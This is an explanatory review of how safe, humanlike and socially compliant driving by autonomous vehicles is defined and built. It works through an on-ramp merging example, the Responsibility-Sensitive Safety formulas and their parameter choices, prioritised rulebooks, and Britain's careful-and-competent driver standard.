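# What counts as safe and socially compliant driving by autonomous vehicles

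## What safe, humanlike and socially compliant driving mean

An autonomous vehicle has an automated driving system that does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. As long as people still drive too, these vehicles operate in mixed traffic, sharing the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Engineers and regulators want them to drive there in a way that is safe, humanlike and socially compliant. Safe driving keeps the risk of crashes and injuries low, though people disagree about how low it should be and whose driving to compare it with. Humanlike driving resembles what human drivers actually do, whether or not they drive well. Socially compliant driving is predictable and meets other road users' reasonable expectations. The three hardly differ on an empty road, but they begin to differ when other road users are nearby.

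### Why driving is a social task

Most encounters on the road are what *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) calls space-sharing conflicts, situations in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. The road users need not be on a collision course yet, as long as one could develop depending on what each does next.

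Suppose an autonomous car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) along an on-ramp towards a dense main-road lane. A human driver in that lane is moving at about the same speed and will reach the merging point at about the same time. If 200 metres of ramp remain, the two have ten seconds to settle who goes first. The car can merge ahead of the human driver, who may then have to slow down. Or it can wait and merge behind, which means losing speed as the ramp runs out and relying on a second gap.

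Traffic law only partly settles what counts as safe and socially compliant driving, and it varies from place to place. According to the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *February Law of the Month*, drivers merging onto a highway must yield to traffic already on it. In neighbouring Illinois, the General Assembly's *Merging traffic* provision covers intersections with lanes for merging traffic. It requires converging drivers to adjust their speed and position to avoid a collision, and gives neither priority. Under rule 259 of Britain's Highway Code, in the part headed *motorways 253 to 273*, joining drivers "should" give priority to motorway traffic and match its speed; the Code reserves "must" for legal duties. New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, teaches drivers to "merge like a zip" where two lanes become one, with vehicles from each lane taking turns.

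Even a clear priority rule does not cover how drivers negotiate with each other. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a general review of how vehicles interact, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) distinguish legal norms from social ones. They point out that in a congested lane change the law forbids a collision but does not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to open a gap. Social norms guide that instead. In one of their examples, a courteous driver on the main road makes room for a car coming off the ramp, and the merging driver understands the offer. A car programmed to assume that nobody ever makes such an offer could wait a long time at the end of the ramp.

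Drivers make and accept these offers mostly through how they move. Markkula and colleagues collected behaviours recorded by earlier observers and found that slowing down usually means yielding and speeding up usually means claiming the space. Explicit signals can be less clear than movement. Flashing headlights, for example, appear on their list both as a way to insist on going first and as a way to let someone else go. They also count a movement as a signal whether or not anyone meant it as one. So if the car on the ramp brakes because its sensor readings are briefly uncertain, the human driver in the main lane sees it as giving way.

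### Where the three goals come apart

Needless braking is the standard example of driving that is safe, at least in the narrow sense that the car hits nothing, but baffling to other drivers. Suppose an autonomous car merging from a ramp brakes even though the gap ahead of a human driver is ample. The human driver speeds up to take the space, the car's software detects that the gap has closed, and whoever is behind the car on the ramp has to brake too. Strict obedience to the law can also baffle other drivers. Wang and colleagues describe an autonomous car that waits a fixed three seconds at every stop sign, leaving other drivers to wonder why it does not move.

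Such confusion may contribute to crashes. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving autonomous vehicles, in which human drivers had rear-ended the autonomous vehicle in 57% of cases. They attribute many of these collisions to the autonomous vehicle doing something the human driver did not anticipate. The figure is only suggestive, because it is a share of crashes rather than a rate per mile, and it is not compared with how often human drivers rear-end one another.

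Tailgating is humanlike but unsafe. Markkula and colleagues list close following among the ways drivers ask a slower vehicle to speed up or move over, and the driver in front usually understands. But at 20 metres per second, a car ten metres behind another covers that distance in half a second. Human drivers can also be hostile. *Relational Archetypes* (2026), a comparison of how people deal with autonomous vehicles and with AI agents, lists anger, aggression, road rage and vengeful driving as part of ordinary traffic, so a system that copied people faithfully would copy some of this behaviour.

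Courtesy can also be hazardous. If an autonomous car in the main lane stops to let someone in from the ramp, it helps the merging driver but puts the driver behind at risk, who had no reason to expect a stationary vehicle in a lane moving at 20 metres per second. The effect may also outlast the incident. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review of mixed-traffic modelling, describes how a driver who has seen an autonomous vehicle stop abruptly may afterwards stay much too far behind it.

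If both parties politely yield, neither goes. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 96 people played a simplified crossing game in which one player controlled a vehicle and the other a pedestrian. Players earned points for passing first, lost points for changing speed and lost a great many for colliding. Over 3,456 encounters, pairs had the best joint scores when one player claimed the crossing and the other gave it up early. Coordination failed when both players held back, as it did when both raced, though the results were less violent.

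### A working definition and its loose parts

Schwarting and colleagues call a car socially compliant if people and other autonomous vehicles can predict what it will do in social dilemmas on the road. A social dilemma is a conflict between a person's short-term interest and the group's longer-term interest. For example, each driver in the main lane saves a moment by closing the gap in front of a ramp, but if all of them do it, congestion grows and they all lose time.

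Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, build on this with a stricter definition. The vehicle must behave predictably and also comply with the social expectations of other road users, including other autonomous vehicles, in situations of intensive interaction such as merging, roundabouts and junctions without signals. They take this to include local driving cultures, norms and cues, formal and informal traffic rules, and the behaviour people expect in the particular context, though these sometimes conflict.

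Predictability looks like the firmest of these ideas, but one proposed measure of it captures humanlikeness instead. Researchers in human-robot interaction define predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a robot's motion, according to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a paper on the main functional-safety standard for cars. The paper proposes to measure it by how far an autonomous vehicle's trajectories depart from records of normal human driving. A car that always merges behind, leaving a long gap, would score as a deviation, even though anyone who has met it before can easily anticipate it. A car that tailgates would score well if the drivers in the records also tailgated.

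Schwarting and colleagues also make this link explicitly, arguing that a system must behave as much like a human as possible to be socially compliant. The crossing game gives some reason to doubt this. When Yang and colleagues built the patterns of the successful encounters into an AI player, its games with people earned a total score 43% higher than games between two people. So it seems possible to coordinate with people better than people usually do with each other. Still, those patterns came from human players at their best, and a two-player keyboard game is quite different from driving on a ramp with cars queued behind.

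"Social expectations" is even vaguer, because expecting something can mean predicting it or thinking it right. Many drivers predict that others will tailgate but resent it. It is also unclear whose expectations count. When an autonomous car merges from a ramp, a human driver in the main lane may expect it to wait while the driver behind it expects it to go, and no manoeuvre satisfies both. Limiting the requirement to reasonable expectations helps only if someone can determine which expectations are reasonable.

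Local differences in driving culture make socially compliant driving hard to scale. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of cooperating autonomous vehicles, treats yielding conventions, lane-change etiquette and acceptable assertiveness as varying between cities as well as between cultures. For example, a driver who merged in Wisconsin as they would under New Zealand's zip rule would be presumptuous. The survey leaves open whether instructing an AI model about a culture changes how it drives on real roads.

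The plainest conflict is between formal and informal rules. Wang and colleagues describe an experienced driver stuck behind a car waiting to turn left, who crosses a solid white line to pass it on the right. This is slightly illegal but helps traffic flow. They add that they are not claiming autonomous vehicles should break the law to fit in. Similarly, if traffic in the main lane is exceeding the speed limit, a car on the ramp cannot both match its speed and obey the limit. Dong and colleagues propose a framework with a separate module that keeps every action within safety limits, so safety overrides sociability, but the framework has no comparable module for deciding between law and custom.

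Researchers acknowledge that the field's terms are unsettled. TU Delft's workshop *Development of Socially-compliant Driving Behaviour for Automated Vehicles* (2023) invited researchers and companies to work towards a common terminology, and its first listed topic was how to define and measure socially compliant driving. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes inferring informal road rules and negotiating in ways others can follow as still largely unsolved problems.

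### How researchers try to build it

Most of the attempts use machine learning. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns sensor data into an action, such as braking or accelerating into a gap. A reward function gives what happens a numerical score, adding points for progress and deducting some for hard braking and many more for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy to raise the total score. Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce recorded human driving, without using a score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from such recordings the reward function that would explain them. If the recorded drivers regularly accept a second's delay to spare someone else a hard stop, the inferred function will deduct points for making others brake hard.

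Dong and colleagues searched four academic databases for work on these tools published up to May 2024 and found 1,327 unique records. They judged 209 relevant from the title and abstract, and reviewed 68 in depth. They sort the methods into five overlapping groups. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, is used in both of the first two.

| Group of methods | What it would mean on the ramp | Main weakness, according to Dong and colleagues |
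|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | Merge as drivers in the recordings merged | Depends on the diversity and quality of the data |
| Reinforcement learning with a model of social utility | Learn to merge under a score that includes the other driver's outcome | Sensitive to the design of the reward function |
| Mathematical models of human behaviour, such as game theory | Calculate how the other driver would respond to each option | Heavy computation; may adapt poorly in real time |
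| Trajectory prediction with social factors | Forecast whether the other driver will make room, then plan | Needs good data on social behaviour |
| Optimised tuning of social parameters | Adjust a setting between selfish and altruistic merging | Can miss implicit or changing cues |

Eleven of the 68 studies cover merging at on-ramps. Twelve concern robots moving among pedestrians or forecasts of where people will walk, rather than cars. More than half of the studies used simulation to train, test or verify their methods, and more than half used recorded traffic. Few included field tests, and Dong and colleagues warn that simulators capture human unpredictability poorly, so results may overstate performance. This weakness is especially serious for research on socially compliant driving, because a simulated driver makes room for a merging car only if programmed to, and a recorded driver does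 not react to the new car at all. The review also omits the studies' findings by design, so readers cannot tell from it which methods work.

The same team discussed the gaps with ten experts, who complained, among other things, that autonomous vehicles drive too defensively and miss implicit signals, such as a driver slowing to yield. The team then ran an online survey about their framework, which they circulated through professional mailing lists and at conferences. They kept 90 of the 99 responses. These came from 29 countries, mostly in Europe and China, with only one from the United States. Forty-nine respondents were researchers, and only two were developers or technicians at car manufacturers.

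The respondents rated the likely effect of socially compliant vehicles at 1.04 for traffic safety and 0.54 for efficiency, on a scale from −3 (strongly worsening) to 3 (strongly improving). These ratings are the mildly optimistic opinions of people close to the field, not measurements of effects on the road. The respondents also rated how much such vehicles need each of nine capabilities. All nine averaged above 4.8 out of 7, and the ability to anticipate other road users' actions scored highest at 6.29. Because the team picked the nine from its own framework, their high ratings are little evidence of what the framework leaves out. The answers about feasibility are more informative. Of six capabilities, the respondents thought adapting to local culture and social norms was the hardest to model mathematically, and the newer definition adds this capability to predictability.

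Researchers, lawyers and companies have filled the gaps in the definition in five ways. The first view is that a car should follow explicit safety rules, with safe distances and proper responses written as formulas so that a car that keeps to them does not cause a crash. The second is that it should match a careful and competent driver, someone skilled, attentive and unimpaired who drives well above the average motorist's standard. The third is that it should drive as ordinary people do. The fourth is that it should consider other road users' interests, so its software would weigh the human driver's delay in the main lane against its own. The fifth is that it should follow local norms and be easy to read, merging the way drivers on that road expect and making clear early on whether it is going ahead or behind.

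## The view that a car should follow explicit safety rules

An autonomous car that follows explicit safety rules must avoid endangering the human driver in the main lane when it merges from a ramp. If nobody is in danger, waiting or making room is a courtesy that the manufacturer can add or leave out.

### Why write the duties down

The best-known set of such duties is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) began with the problem of proving safety by driving many miles and counting crashes. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argued that society would want machines to be about a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about a billion hours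 of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the count would have to start again after any change to the software that plans the car's movements.

Engineers can check a written rule without waiting for crashes. Under stated assumptions, they can prove that a car which obeys it will not hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this for the following-distance part of RSS, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof also applies to code compiled from the model.

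Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues note in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* that a formal definition of safe driving could be used in certification and legal cases. After a crash, both sides could use the speeds and distances in the car's log to argue about whether it had followed its safety rules. They would have much less basis for argument if the only explanation for the car's behavior were the inner workings of a neural network.

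### The five rules and the proper response

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where the view is limited.
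5. Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

The rule about right of way limits what the driver who has it may do. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to do so. Likewise, if the autonomous car has entered the main lane at a safe distance, a human driver in that lane may not hit it on the grounds of having priority.

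In RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars travelling side by side are already too close lengthwise, so danger begins when they get too close sideways as well, and the proper response is to stop moving sideways. For cars in the same lane, danger begins when the following distance becomes too short. After a brief response time, the driver behind must brake at a set rate or harder until the distance is safe again. The driver in front must not brake harder than a set maximum.

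Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that following the rules prevents collisions, reasoning from one safe moment to the next. Two cars cannot collide until the distance between them has become unsafe. The safe distance is long enough that, if both cars respond properly from the moment they lose it, they either recover it or stop in time.

Under RSS, a car works out its response to each neighbouring car separately and then obeys the strictest limit. This keeps the computation manageable, but only because the duties never contradict each other. If a car also had to speed up a little whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to speed up for that driver while braking for the car ahead. Resolving such contradictions would mean considering all the cars together, which takes more computation and a different proof. This is a technical reason, in addition to the moral one, for leaving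 duties of accommodation out of RSS.

According to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model*, a car that applies RSS will never initiate a dangerous situation and so will never cause an accident. It could still be in one, because a car with others on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. "Cause" also has a special meaning here. RSS holds a driver responsible for a crash only if that driver did not respond properly, but a court might judge responsibility differently.

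The guarantee covers the car's decisions, so it does not extend to worn brakes, and sensors that miss a vehicle need separate safeguards. It also does not hold when its assumptions are false. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind RSS, gives the example of a collision caused by a comet, for which the car is not held responsible. In some collisions, no one is held responsible. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, the car behind may hit that vehicle despite having kept a safe distance from the car it was following. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would happen if all road users responded properly, but in mixed traffic many will not.

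### A 40-metre gap

To find the safe following distance, RSS takes the longest distance the rear car might need to stop and subtracts the shortest distance in which the front car might stop:

d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − w²/(2b_max))

Here d is the safe distance in metres, v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate in that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The "max" sets the distance to zero if the rest of the formula is negative.

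Suppose the cars in the merge are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². If the rear car accelerates at that maximum while its driver or software responds, it covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. A front car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres, so the rear car travels about 43 metres farther.

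To merge, the autonomous car needs a safe distance ahead, a safe distance behind and space for its own length, say five metres. The table compares these strict assumptions with more lenient ones, in which every car brakes at 6 m/s².

| | Strict assumptions | Lenient assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at least (b_min) | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Front car brakes at most (b_max) | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
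| Safe following distance | about 43 m | about 16 m |
| Gap needed to merge | about 91 m | about 36 m |
| Decision about a 40 m gap | Refuse | Take |

These parameters are illustrative. The formula, the road and the other drivers are the same in both columns, but one car merges and the other remains on the ramp because the assumed braking and reaction values differ. Choosing these values is therefore a social judgement. Assuming that the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s² rather than 6 guards against a rarer emergency. If the driver behind is assumed to be able to brake at 6 m/s² rather than 4, the merge demands more of someone who had no say in it.

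Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that b_max, the hardest braking the car assumes of a driver ahead, involves a tradeoff. A higher value leaves fewer cases in which a driver brakes harder than assumed, but it makes the car drive more defensively. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They also argue that a careful driver can sometimes make others adjust, because a car that always waited for a gap large enough to avoid this would block traffic in most societies. RSS therefore allows the autonomous car to merge even if a human driver has to slow down, as long as that driver can do so safely under the assumed values.

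Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. This can happen when the rear car has the better brakes. At the same speeds as before, if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero, since the rear car stops in much less space. But the rear car closes in by about 2.4 metres before its better brakes take effect, so it would crash if it began one metre behind. The original proof avoids this case by assuming that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula for cases where it cannot.

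### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the parameters. The closest thing so far to an agreed approach is IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the international engineering association IEEE. According to IEEE's working group on ADS Behavioral Safety, the standard defines, for a set of driving scenarios, the minimum assumptions that a safety model must consider about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. For example, a model might need an assumption about how hard the car ahead could brake, which can be expressed as an upper bound.

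A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers ways to identify defensible values or ranges for the bound and to check them against different performance targets. The 2022 standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not claim to guarantee overall safety. IEEE has approved an amendment to it, 2846a-2025.

Without official values, researchers and companies choose their own. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, published an open software library for RSS, and Intel's *Parameter Discussion* describes the values there as "only suggestions and open for discussion". *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) tests formal descriptions of dangerous situations on drone recordings of German motorways. It sets the rear car's braking at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly matches the gap German drivers learn to leave, which in metres is half their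 speed in kilometres per hour, or 50 metres at 100 km/h.

Another option is to fit the parameters to what drivers do. In *AV Safety Metrics*, a presentation for Intel, Elli (2021) used three hours of recordings from two Los Angeles freeway sites, with more than 30,000 vehicles. An optimiser searched for the parameters that brought the RSS distance closest to the distances drivers kept, while staying consistent with the rare cases of hard braking. The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds. Elli then replaced it with 0.5 seconds, the assumed response time of an autonomous vehicle.

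That substitution is reasonable when the autonomous vehicle is behind another car, but on the ramp the driver behind the merging car is human. Using 1.92 seconds for that driver in the lenient calculation raises the safe distance behind from 16 metres to about 66. The whole gap must then be about 87 metres, so the car would not merge into the 40-metre gap after all. This calculation mixes one fitted value with illustrative ones, so only the direction of the change is informative. The lenient braking value also looks optimistic compared with the Los Angeles data. Elli classed braking at 4 m/s² or harder as safety-critical, and such events made up 0.15% of cases.

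RSS's safe distance is supposed to follow from physics and a duty of care, but fitting its parameters to traffic makes it partly reflect how closely people in Los Angeles already follow one another. If most of them follow too closely, the calibrated distance will tend to be too short as well. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting how other vehicles will move, goes further and infers acceleration and braking limits from the recent movements of surrounding traffic, partly to make RSS less conservative.

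### When rules conflict

RSS is about collisions, but a car also has to deal with lane markings, speed limits, passengers' comfort and other demands. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, developed at the autonomous-driving company nuTonomy, for settling conflicts between such demands in advance. A rule here is a score for how badly an outcome violates a demand, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed limit might be the time spent above it, so that a car that has to break the limit does so as briefly as possible.

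A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on one rule, it does better on a more important one. In one example, a car meets an obstacle and has four options. A 1 in the table marks a violation.

| Option | Stuck behind obstacle | Too close to obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Length of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
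| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer still |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longest |

Suppose the developers rank getting stuck as the worst violation, followed by passing too close, crossing the lane boundary, and taking a long path. The car first eliminates option A, the only one that leaves it stuck, and then B, which passes too close to the obstacle. C and D both cross the lane boundary, so the car takes C, which is shorter. If the developers had ranked crossing the boundary as worse than passing too close, the car would have eliminated C and D after A and taken B, squeezing past the obstacle in its own lane.

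Developers can also leave clearance and the lane boundary unranked, in which case the rulebook permits either B or C. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage. They think national regulations should ideally set the main priorities after public debate, and developers should settle the rest. An international rulebook could contain the rules that apply everywhere, with local rules ranked below them. The car could also learn some values from local traffic, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, but the safety rules would still take priority.

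A ranking can also account for blame. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car cannot stop before an obstacle, and the only way around it leads into an oncoming vehicle. If the rule against collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above the rule against collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. They say this captures the idea behind RSS. Most people would probably agree with that choice, but the same ranking could make the car choose a deadlier crash over a milder one just because somebody else would be to blame for it, unless a rule about harm ranked higher.

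Later work has made these comparisons more exact. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) groups rules into classes of equal priority. It compares two paths by the most important class of rule each breaks and, if that class is the same, by how badly each breaks the rules in it. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing driving software against ranked rules, divides the rules into five groups: safety-critical rules, road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, social interpretability and passenger comfort. Its rankings are only reference points, because priorities change with the situation, such as when an emergency vehicle approaches.

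Ordinary driving rules regularly conflict on real streets. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, an opinion article (Tsipursky, 2026), gives the example of a police officer waving traffic through against the usual signal. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky wants those standards to make manufacturers identify situations in which rules may conflict and demonstrate what their vehicles do in each.

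Traffic law needs translating before software can rank it or obey it. Many researchers translate it into temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to statements that are true or false. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote a set of rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. Linear temporal logic can express that something must happen eventually, but not how soon. Metric temporal logic adds time limits. A rule that a car which gets too close to the one in front must restore a safe distance within two seconds might look like this:

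G (too close → F[0,2] safe distance)

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,2] means "at some point in the next two seconds". Software can check any recorded or planned drive against a rule written this way. Researchers used to translate the rules by hand. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a large language model to translate written traffic rules into metric temporal logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, cites work on checking compliance with rules that have exceptions, and on language models that look up regulations before deciding how to drive.

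Translating traffic law into formal rules makes conflicts within it easier to find. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) suggests running the formalised rules together to see which ones conflict. The conflicts must still be resolved once they are found. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a prototype that works out which rules of Britain's Highway Code apply at a given moment and passes them to the car. When two "should" rules conflict, the car may obey either or neither. Under rule 259, for example, a car joining from a ramp should give priority to traffic in the lane and match its speed. If the ramp is short and the lane is dense, the car may be unable to do both, and the prototype would leave the choice to the car.

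### Does it make cars too cautious?

Data from Shanghai partly support the complaint that RSS makes cars timid. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 6,146 recorded cases of one car following another on a freeway, including 223 near-crashes. They simulated the same situations with cars following RSS and found the original version overly conservative, partly because it always assumes the rear car might be accelerating as hard as it can. They replaced that assumption with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier and added a small gap for cars at a standstill. In the strict ramp example, this would reduce the following distance for a rear car at steady speed from 43 metres to 35, not counting the added gap.

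Cars using the modified rules drove faster on average and followed more closely. They were also safer than the human drivers in the recordings. RSS reduced the severity of at least 80% of the near-crashes. With one of the two control methods tested, the shortest time to collision (the time left before impact if neither car changes speed) rose from an average of 1.65 seconds to 4.08 seconds in most of the near-crashes. These were simulations of cars following each other, so the results provide little evidence about merging or about drivers who cut into the longer gaps.

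RSS is harder to apply in bad weather. Koopman and colleagues note that the safe distance on an icy hill is so much longer than on a flat, dry road that few people would want to use a car that always assumed the worst. Yet a car that assumed the road was dry would be unsafe on ice. They suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own limits and proof. The uncertainty is then whether the car has recognised the right category.

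Defenders of RSS reply that its level of caution can be adjusted. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) agrees that assuming the worst of everyone would slow traffic and annoy other drivers, and presents the parameters as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". *Vision Zero* (2019) extends RSS to systems that assist human drivers and argues that this can eliminate accidents without reducing the flow of traffic.

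A car that responds quickly can also follow closely and still be safe. In the ramp example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds nearly four metres to the strict following distance. Cars that depend on a remote computer respond more slowly, so they need to keep a longer distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model to these cars.

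These replies show that RSS does not have to make a car overly cautious. But loosening the parameters means the assumptions will fail in more situations, and the safety guarantee does not hold when they fail. The proof holds equally for the strict and the lenient car on the ramp, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

### What the numbers leave out

A deeper objection is that legal words such as "reasonable" are deliberately vague, so that a court can consider circumstances nobody foresaw when writing the rule. Esterle and colleagues call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined", which an engineer sees as a defect to fix. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the norms behind reasonable care are fluid and that courts clarify them case by case, so they call RSS an interpretation of the duty of care. They reply that a car needs some interpretation to drive at all, and that it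 is better for regulators to debate the numbers beforehand than for each company to choose its own in private.

That is a good argument for writing the numbers down, but it does not show that a car following them is driving reasonably. If children are playing beside the road, a court may expect more care than the assumed values require. IEEE's standard does not solve this problem, because someone still has to decide which behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable".

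Critics also object that RSS leaves out what other drivers expect. RSS restricts the car's behavior only in dangerous situations. An autonomous car could speed up on the ramp, hesitate, speed up again and merge into a large enough gap, complying throughout but leaving the human driver in the main lane with no idea what it was going to do. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pride and Prejudice* that mixed traffic becomes unsafe and inefficient when people and autonomous vehicles misread each other's intentions, and that human drivers may bully cars they know to be cautious. When they added signals of intention to a model of human lane changing, its errors in predicting mandatory lane changes fell by up to 20%, so drivers seem to respond to these signals as well as to distances.

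Mobileye answers that RSS does include the informal rules of the road. An experienced driver slows down near a parked van in case someone steps out from behind it, and RSS requires similar care. Mobileye's claim holds for the unwritten rules that prevent collisions, but less so for those that drivers use to show others what they are about to do. RSS leaves these to the rest of the driving software, which its makers can design to be as clear or courteous as they like within the safety limits.

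Rulebooks can include such behaviour directly. *ScenicRules*, for example, has rules for social interpretability, which make the car more predictable to those around it. Developers then have to decide how to rank predictability against other goals. If it ranks below comfort, the car on the ramp may avoid the firm early acceleration that would have shown the human driver it was going first.

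## The view that a car should match a careful and competent driver

RSS can be used to prove that a car keeps a safe distance, but someone still has to decide which distances are reasonable. The second view settles this by requiring the car to drive at least as safely as a skilled, attentive and sober driver, whom British law calls "careful and competent". The United Nations' vehicle rules use "competent and careful" for the same idea.

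### Why compare a car with a person

*Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), research published by the British government, describes the careful and competent driver as the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely. If an autonomous car and a human driver collided where a ramp joins a main road, a court could ask whether each had driven as a careful and competent driver would.

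The standard also leaves out bad driving that a standard based on the average driver would include. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on Britain's draft safety principles, notes that "average" drivers include people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. The department therefore expects cars that match careful and competent drivers to make roads safer. The gain would be smaller if the cars mostly replaced people who already drove well.

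Public support for the standard seems moderate. The department commissioned six workshops in three places in the UK, where members of the public learned about the standard and discussed it. They were more accepting when it was clear that the standard was higher than average driving. Participants often found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. They explained it more through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions, than through crash statistics. One suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

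Some people want a higher standard. The department cites a report by DG Cities, which found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support for autonomous vehicles. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, reported a national survey of 2,130 adults in which 68% wanted stricter vehicle safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for traditional cars, and 3% wanted less strict ones. But 79% also supported, at least somewhat, a "vision test" to show that an autonomous vehicle detects and responds to others as well as a human driver would. At least 47% must have both wanted stricter standards and supported the test, so people can want strict rules and still accept a human driver as the benchmark.

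### From three options to a law

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission published a joint report on automated vehicles in January 2022, after a four-year review. They had proposed three possible standards for an autonomous vehicle:

1. It matches a competent and careful driver.
2. It matches someone who causes no accidents for which they are to blame.
3. It is safer on the whole than an average driver.

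The average driver is the easiest standard to express as a statistic, but a fleet could meet it while making mistakes that no careful driver would make, provided it avoided enough of the common ones. A driver who never causes an accident through their own fault is a stricter standard, but it covers only crashes and blame, so a car that regularly hesitated at the end of a ramp could still meet it. The competent and careful driver is harder to measure than either, but this standard covers how someone drives as well as how often they crash.

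Everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation agreed that autonomous vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. Beyond that they disagreed, so the Commissions recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard. The government of the day proposed "competent and careful" as the standard. In its own consultation, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

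The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without those vehicles. The secretary must pay particular regard to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

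The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the draft statement of June 2026 sets the minimum at "equivalent" to it. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a higher standard. When it asked people what better-than-careful driving would look like, many of the behaviours they listed also fitted careful and competent driving. The department also expects that a stricter British rule would delay deployment and its safety benefits. One respondent warned that if autonomous vehicles drove too cautiously, human drivers might become more aggressive.

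The argument from definition is weak because the department also concedes that its consultation produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. The argument from delay is stronger, but it depends on the cars being as safe as the department hopes.

### What the British draft asks of a car

The draft describes how a car should behave and sets no numerical crash target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The transport secretary has to decide on a vehicle before it is on the road in large numbers, but crash figures only become available afterwards. In the short to medium term, small British trials will not produce enough data to show whether a vehicle meets a target. The crash rate for human drivers is also uncertain, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Assessors can observe behaviour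 much sooner, in simulation, on a test track or on real roads.

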